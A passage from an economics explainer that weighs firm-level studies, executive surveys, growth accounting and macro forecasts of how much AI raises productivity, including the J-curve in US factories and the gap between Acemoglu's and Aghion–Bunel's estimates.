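| Same controls, instrumental variables | 289 | 112 to 614 |
| Growth from 2017 to 2018 | 1.2 | 0 to 2.4 |
| Growth from 2017 to 2018, instrumental variables | 6.3 | 0.2 to 13 |

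The estimate falls by more than half when the comparison controls for a few other firm characteristics, much as the big data estimate did in the Netherlands. None of the controls in the second row measures management, so some selection bias probably remains.

The 289 percent estimate would mean that AI lets a firm sell almost four times as much with the same staff, equipment and purchases. Czarnitzki and colleagues say coefficients this high don't seem intuitive. The instruments still pass the usual test of whether they give similar estimates (p = 0.69), so passing that test does little to guarantee that an estimate is right. One of the instruments is past spending on innovation per employee, which very likely raises sales by itself.

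The growth estimates remove permanent differences between firms, but the survey recorded AI use only once. Czarnitzki and colleagues therefore had to assume that firms using AI in 2018 had invested in it recently. A firm that had used AI since 2012 counts as a new investor, although most of its gain may have come years earlier. The German data are compatible with both a 7 percent gain from AI and a gain close to zero.

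### The J-curve in American factories

In the productivity J-curve, productivity dips after firms adopt a new technology and later rises above its starting level. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam power took almost half a century to raise measured productivity in the United States, and productivity growth was also weak for about 25 years after engineers developed electric motors and internal combustion engines.

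Suppose a plant loses 3 percent of a year's output in its first year with AI and 1 percent in its second, then gains 2 percent in every later year. It would not make up its losses until the end of the fourth year.

Part of such a dip can be an accounting effect, because the accounts leave out the know-how and databases that staff build. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that factories also had real losses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to measure how widely plants relied on AI in 2021, before the spread of generative AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after detailed controls for other technology, management and education. A separate comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 found a fall of about 2 percent per standard deviation. These losses are more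 striking because good firms adopting AI would normally push the estimate up.

An instrumental variable estimate puts the loss at 44 percent, which is much harder to trust. The instrument is whether a plant's manager did not list a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Only about 12 percent of managers listed it. The other 88 percent must include many who had never looked into AI, and a manager who has studied a technology closely enough to know which skills are missing may well run a better plant. The plants that didn't report this barrier were less productive. McElheran and colleagues read this as a sign that managers' answers don't simply reflect general competence, but this kind of selection would produce the same result.

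The method also magnifies any such bias. Plants that didn't report the barrier used slightly over 8 percent more AI. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, the calculation is:

−0.047 / 0.08 ≈ −0.59, or a loss of about 44 percent

A productivity gap of less than 5 percent between the two groups of plants is then enough to produce the whole estimate. McElheran and colleagues have a good reply. In workshops that make custom products and in single-site firms, the barrier had no significant link with AI use, and they found no significant productivity gap. If better managers explained the result, the gap should probably appear there too. Even so, they apply the 44 percent estimate only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, about 3 percent of their sample. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described the evidence as causal, but the December 2025 version says the aim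 is not to provide definitive causal estimates.

The signs of disruption are more informative than the size of the loss. In estimates using the same instrument, plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. Older plants lost the most, and they also dropped management practices that had helped them, such as having ordinary employees review performance figures. If these findings are right, AI can damage an existing complement before a plant has built new ones.

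The later gains appear among firms that already used AI in 2017, whose sales, employment and labour productivity grew faster than other firms' over the next four years. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2 percent more for each standard deviation of AI use. That is roughly the size of the earlier loss, so the figures show a recovery more clearly than a net gain. They also cover only firms that survived until 2021, and McElheran and colleagues can't tell when, on average, the gains begin to exceed the losses.

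### Studies and surveys from 2026

The European working paper *AI adoption, productivity and employment* found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, with no fall in employment. It covers more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. To deal with selection, the researchers matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the Americans' adoption rate as an instrument. This helps because a Dutch firm's unusually good manager, for example, can't affect how many American firms use AI. But the kinds of business where AI is popular may be growing in both places for other reasons, such as rising demand for online services, and the estimate would wrongly include that growth as an effect of AI. The 4 percent gain also came with more equipment and software per worker, so firms didn't achieve it with the same inputs.

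Large American companies show no such clear pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at different depths of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025 and finds that it wasn't consistently higher at the firms that adopted AI most deeply. This simple comparison isn't designed to isolate the effect of AI. The paper notes that firms outside the technology sector may adopt AI because their employees are less productive, which would hide a gain.

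Productivity gains may also depend on whether a firm develops its own AI or buys it. *From the firm- to the application-level*, Fulvio Castellacci's review of 44 firm-level studies, describes French research in which firms that developed their own AI still showed productivity gains after controls for selection, but firms that bought it did not. Only four of the 44 studies recorded what firms used AI for, so most of them average the effects of different uses, such as customer chatbots and machine scheduling.

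*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how AI had affected sales per employee at their own firms over the past three years. About 89 percent reported no effect. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent over the three years, or about 0.1 percent a year.

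The executives expected more from the next three years, an average gain of 1.4 percent. The survey offered only broad categories, so the researchers counted a small gain (under 5 percent) as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. With 25 percent of firms expecting a small gain and 12 percent a large one, the calculation is roughly:

0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5 percent

The few firms that expected a loss bring the average down to 1.4 percent. This result depends heavily on counting "large" as 7.5 percent. If the executives who chose "large" had 20 percent in mind, the average would be about 3 percent.

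The respondents know their companies well, and Yotzov and colleagues show that their forecasts of sales and employment a year ahead have been fairly accurate. But predicting sales is easier than knowing what sales would have been without AI. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If it makes those hours 30 percent more productive, the gain over a 40-hour week is only 1.1 percent, so the small effects so far are about what we would expect from such light use.

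### How many firms use AI

Adoption figures vary even more than productivity estimates, mostly because surveys ask different questions.

| Who answered | When | Share using AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| German firms in the innovation survey | 2018 | 7 |
| US manufacturing plants, any use | 2021 | 23 |
| US businesses, Census Bureau survey | February 2024 | 5 |
| US businesses, Census Bureau survey | December 2025 | 18 |
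| Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69 |
| US executives in the same survey | November 2025 | 78 |

The figure for factories comes from *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The share for the same plants falls to 13 percent under a narrower definition of AI. Yotzov and colleagues, who also cite the Census Bureau figures, counted a firm as a user if it ticked any item on a list from text generation to robotics. Castellacci cites a study in which 7 percent of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services and 17 percent said they did in any business function.

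There is less doubt that AI adoption is rising. In the British part of the executive survey, the share rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. Carollo and colleagues conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### From some firms to the whole economy

Suppose a data tool raises productivity by 7 percent in firms that produce 30 percent of a country's output, and nothing else changes. Total output rises by:

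0.30 × 7 = 2.1 percent

This one-time gain, spread evenly over ten years, adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. With the final Dutch estimate of 1.4 percent, the total gain is 0.42 percent, or 0.04 points a year, which is too small to notice in national statistics.

The 30 percent must be a share of output, not of firms. Large firms adopt more often, so the two shares can differ a lot. In February 2024, for example, 5 percent of US businesses used AI, but those businesses employed 9 percent of workers. Only new adopters add to future growth. If firms producing 20 of the 30 percent already have the tool, today's output includes their gain, and the firms producing the other 10 percent would add only 0.7 percent.

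The example also treats the 7 percent as a gain in value added, which makes up a country's total output. If sales rose by 7 percent instead while purchases stayed the same, and value added were 40 percent of sales, as at the furniture maker, these firms' value added would rise by 17.5 percent and total output by 5.25 percent.

Effects on other firms can then move the total in either direction:

| Assumption | Total gain if adopters gain 7 percent | Total gain if adopters gain 1.4 percent |
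|---|---|---|
| No effect on other firms | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| Half the gain is business taken from rivals | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Other firms gain a fifth as much in total as adopters do | 2.5 | 0.50 |

Spillovers like those in the last row arise when a supplier passes on lower costs or when employees take what they have learned to their next job. McElheran and colleagues report a large spillover inside companies, with labour productivity 40 percent higher at plants that didn't use AI but belonged to firms that did. That estimate relies on a variant of the doubtful instrument, so its size deserves little weight. New products can also add more to the total than their sellers' accounts show, because some of the benefit goes to customers who would have paid more.

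The effect on total output also depends on what happens to workers. The executives who expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent also expect it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent, so they expect output to rise by only about 0.8 percent. (The productivity and employment figures are averages over all firms, not just those using AI, so they don't need multiplying by an adoption rate.) The economy gets the full 1.4 percent only if the people these firms no longer employ find equally productive work elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Larger companies expected cuts and smaller ones modest growth, which suggests that some workers may move from larger firms to smaller ones.

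### Data as a form of investment

Growth accounting starts from the economy as a whole and avoids adding up firms. It splits growth in output per hour into the contributions of different assets and of workers' skills, plus total factor productivity. For each asset:

contribution = the asset's share of income × growth in the asset per hour worked

If an asset earns 2 percent of national income and the amount of it per hour worked grows by 5 percent a year, it adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

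Official accounts count software and databases as investment but leave out raw data and some analysis. Goodridge, Haskel and Edquist (2021), in *We See Data Everywhere Except in the Productivity Statistics*, used labour force surveys to estimate how many Europeans work on creating such assets. The answer was 1.4 percent of employment in the EU between 2011 and 2018, including people who write software. They then added the missing data assets to the accounts of 13 countries for 2011 to 2016:

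| | Official definition | Data assets included |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth (percent a year) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Contribution of software and data (points a year) | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The contribution of software and data more than triples, to 0.10 points a year, but that would still add only about 1 percent to output per hour over a decade. Labour productivity growth rises by 0.04 points, less than the extra 0.07 points from software and data, so the remaining 0.03 points must come from growth that the official accounts attribute to something else.

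These figures can't test the 7 percent claim, because growth accounting assumes that each asset contributes what it earns. If data were far more productive than its cost suggests, the excess would appear in total factor productivity, where nobody could separate it from the effects of better management or luck. The figures show that ordinary returns on data investment were a minor part of European growth in those years.

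British figures look much larger because they cover more. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) puts data investment at £287 to £303 billion, or 11 to 12 percent of the country's value added, compared with 9 to 10 percent in 2009. This includes all research and development, purchased software, mineral exploration and artistic originals. After inflation, the total grew by 3.6 to 4.1 percent a year. The public sector accounted for 16 percent of the total. Its data investment hardly grew in the decade before 2019, then grew by about 9 percent a year from 2019 to 2024.

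This is a measure of spending, not of what the country gained from it. The statisticians value data that organisations create for themselves at the cost of producing it, mainly wages. If AI let half as many people build the same databases, measured investment would fall even though nothing had been lost. The statisticians also applied working habits from a single survey in 2022 and 2023 to all years, so they may have overstated investment in the early years and understated its growth.

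### Forecasts of AI's total effect

Most economy-wide forecasts start from tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the approach in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them:

gain = share of output from exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × cost savings × labour's share

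Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66 percent over ten years

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8 percent over ten years

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten because the inputs are multiplied together. Most of the gap comes from the share of the economy's work that AI would take over within a decade. Acemoglu assumed less than 5 percent (0.20 × 0.23), and Aghion and Bunel assumed 30 percent.

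Acemoglu's forecast was reasonable given the evidence available in 2024, when AI mostly helped people with short tasks, but it is now out of date. Because agents can complete long tasks alone, his figures for the share of work AI affects and the resulting cost savings are probably both too low. Firms still have to adopt these agents before output changes.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, economists at the OECD, adapted Acemoglu's approach in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They assumed that AI raises productivity by 30 percent in the tasks it can speed up, based on the three most precisely estimated effects from earlier studies. They then estimated the share of such tasks in each industry and the share of firms that will use AI regularly by 2034. If AI can speed up 60 percent of the tasks in finance and half the firms use it, the industry's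 productivity rises 9 percent over ten years (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50). If AI can speed up only 20 percent of the tasks in construction and half the firms use it, productivity there rises 3 percent.

The slow adoption scenario follows the spread of electricity, the medium one computers and the internet, and the fast one mobile phones. The estimated gains range from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and professional services industries, and from 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. By comparison, information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom that began in the mid-1990s.

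The firm studies cast doubt on the 30 percent input. If it is right, a firm with half its tasks exposed to AI should gain 15 percent when it uses AI for all of those tasks. The European study found a gain of 4 percent, and the executives reported almost none. Light use and the J-curve could explain the gap, in which case the gains are still to come. But researchers also tend to run experiments on tasks that suit AI, and some of the time saved on a task never becomes output.

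The largest forecasts come from assuming that AI will do much more of the work. In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and their co-authors published three scenarios in a paper hosted by Anthropic, an AI company with a commercial interest in the subject. The table shows their results beside the others.

| Forecast | What it measures | Period | Gain (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | Ten years | 0.07 |
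| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | Ten years | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | Labour productivity | Ten years | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Korinek and co-authors, modest | Total factor productivity | Six years to 2030 | 0.12 |
| Korinek and co-authors, substantial | Total factor productivity | Six years to 2030 | 0.51 |
| Korinek and co-authors, extreme | Total factor productivity | Six years to 2030 | 2.10 |

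In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60 percent of the work in those tasks, and productivity in that work more than doubles. Total factor productivity is then 13.4 percent higher by 2030.

Automated research could have even larger effects, because it would raise the growth rate of output and not just its level. Suppose better technology normally adds 1 percent a year to productivity, and AI doubles the rate of useful discoveries. After ten years of 2 percent growth, productivity would be about 10 percent higher than without AI (1.02¹⁰ / 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10), and the gap would keep growing. Carollo and colleagues think AI already seems to be speeding up research, and one of their examples is recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, a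 short news item on work by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors, reports scenarios ranging from a doubling of scientific output in some fields to a 15-fold increase in computer science and statistics.

Whether such numbers carry over to total output depends on the work that AI can't do. A drug that AI designs in a day, for example, still needs years of trials. If half of the work behind every product becomes ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, the time needed falls to 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, and output rises by 82 percent rather than tenfold. That would still be many times larger than any estimate from data tools. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in 2021 that AI would have to cover all human tasks before growth could accelerate without limit. Those who expect enormous effects reply that AI keeps taking over more tasks,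 and that robots may eventually do the physical ones. The firm studies can't settle this, because no firm in them had automated more than a small part of its work.

National statistics rule out an extreme scenario having begun by mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis that June, judge that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity growth so far. Growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread. An extra 2 percentage points a year would soon be visible in these figures, but an extra 0.1 points would not, so the data can't yet distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from no effect. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.
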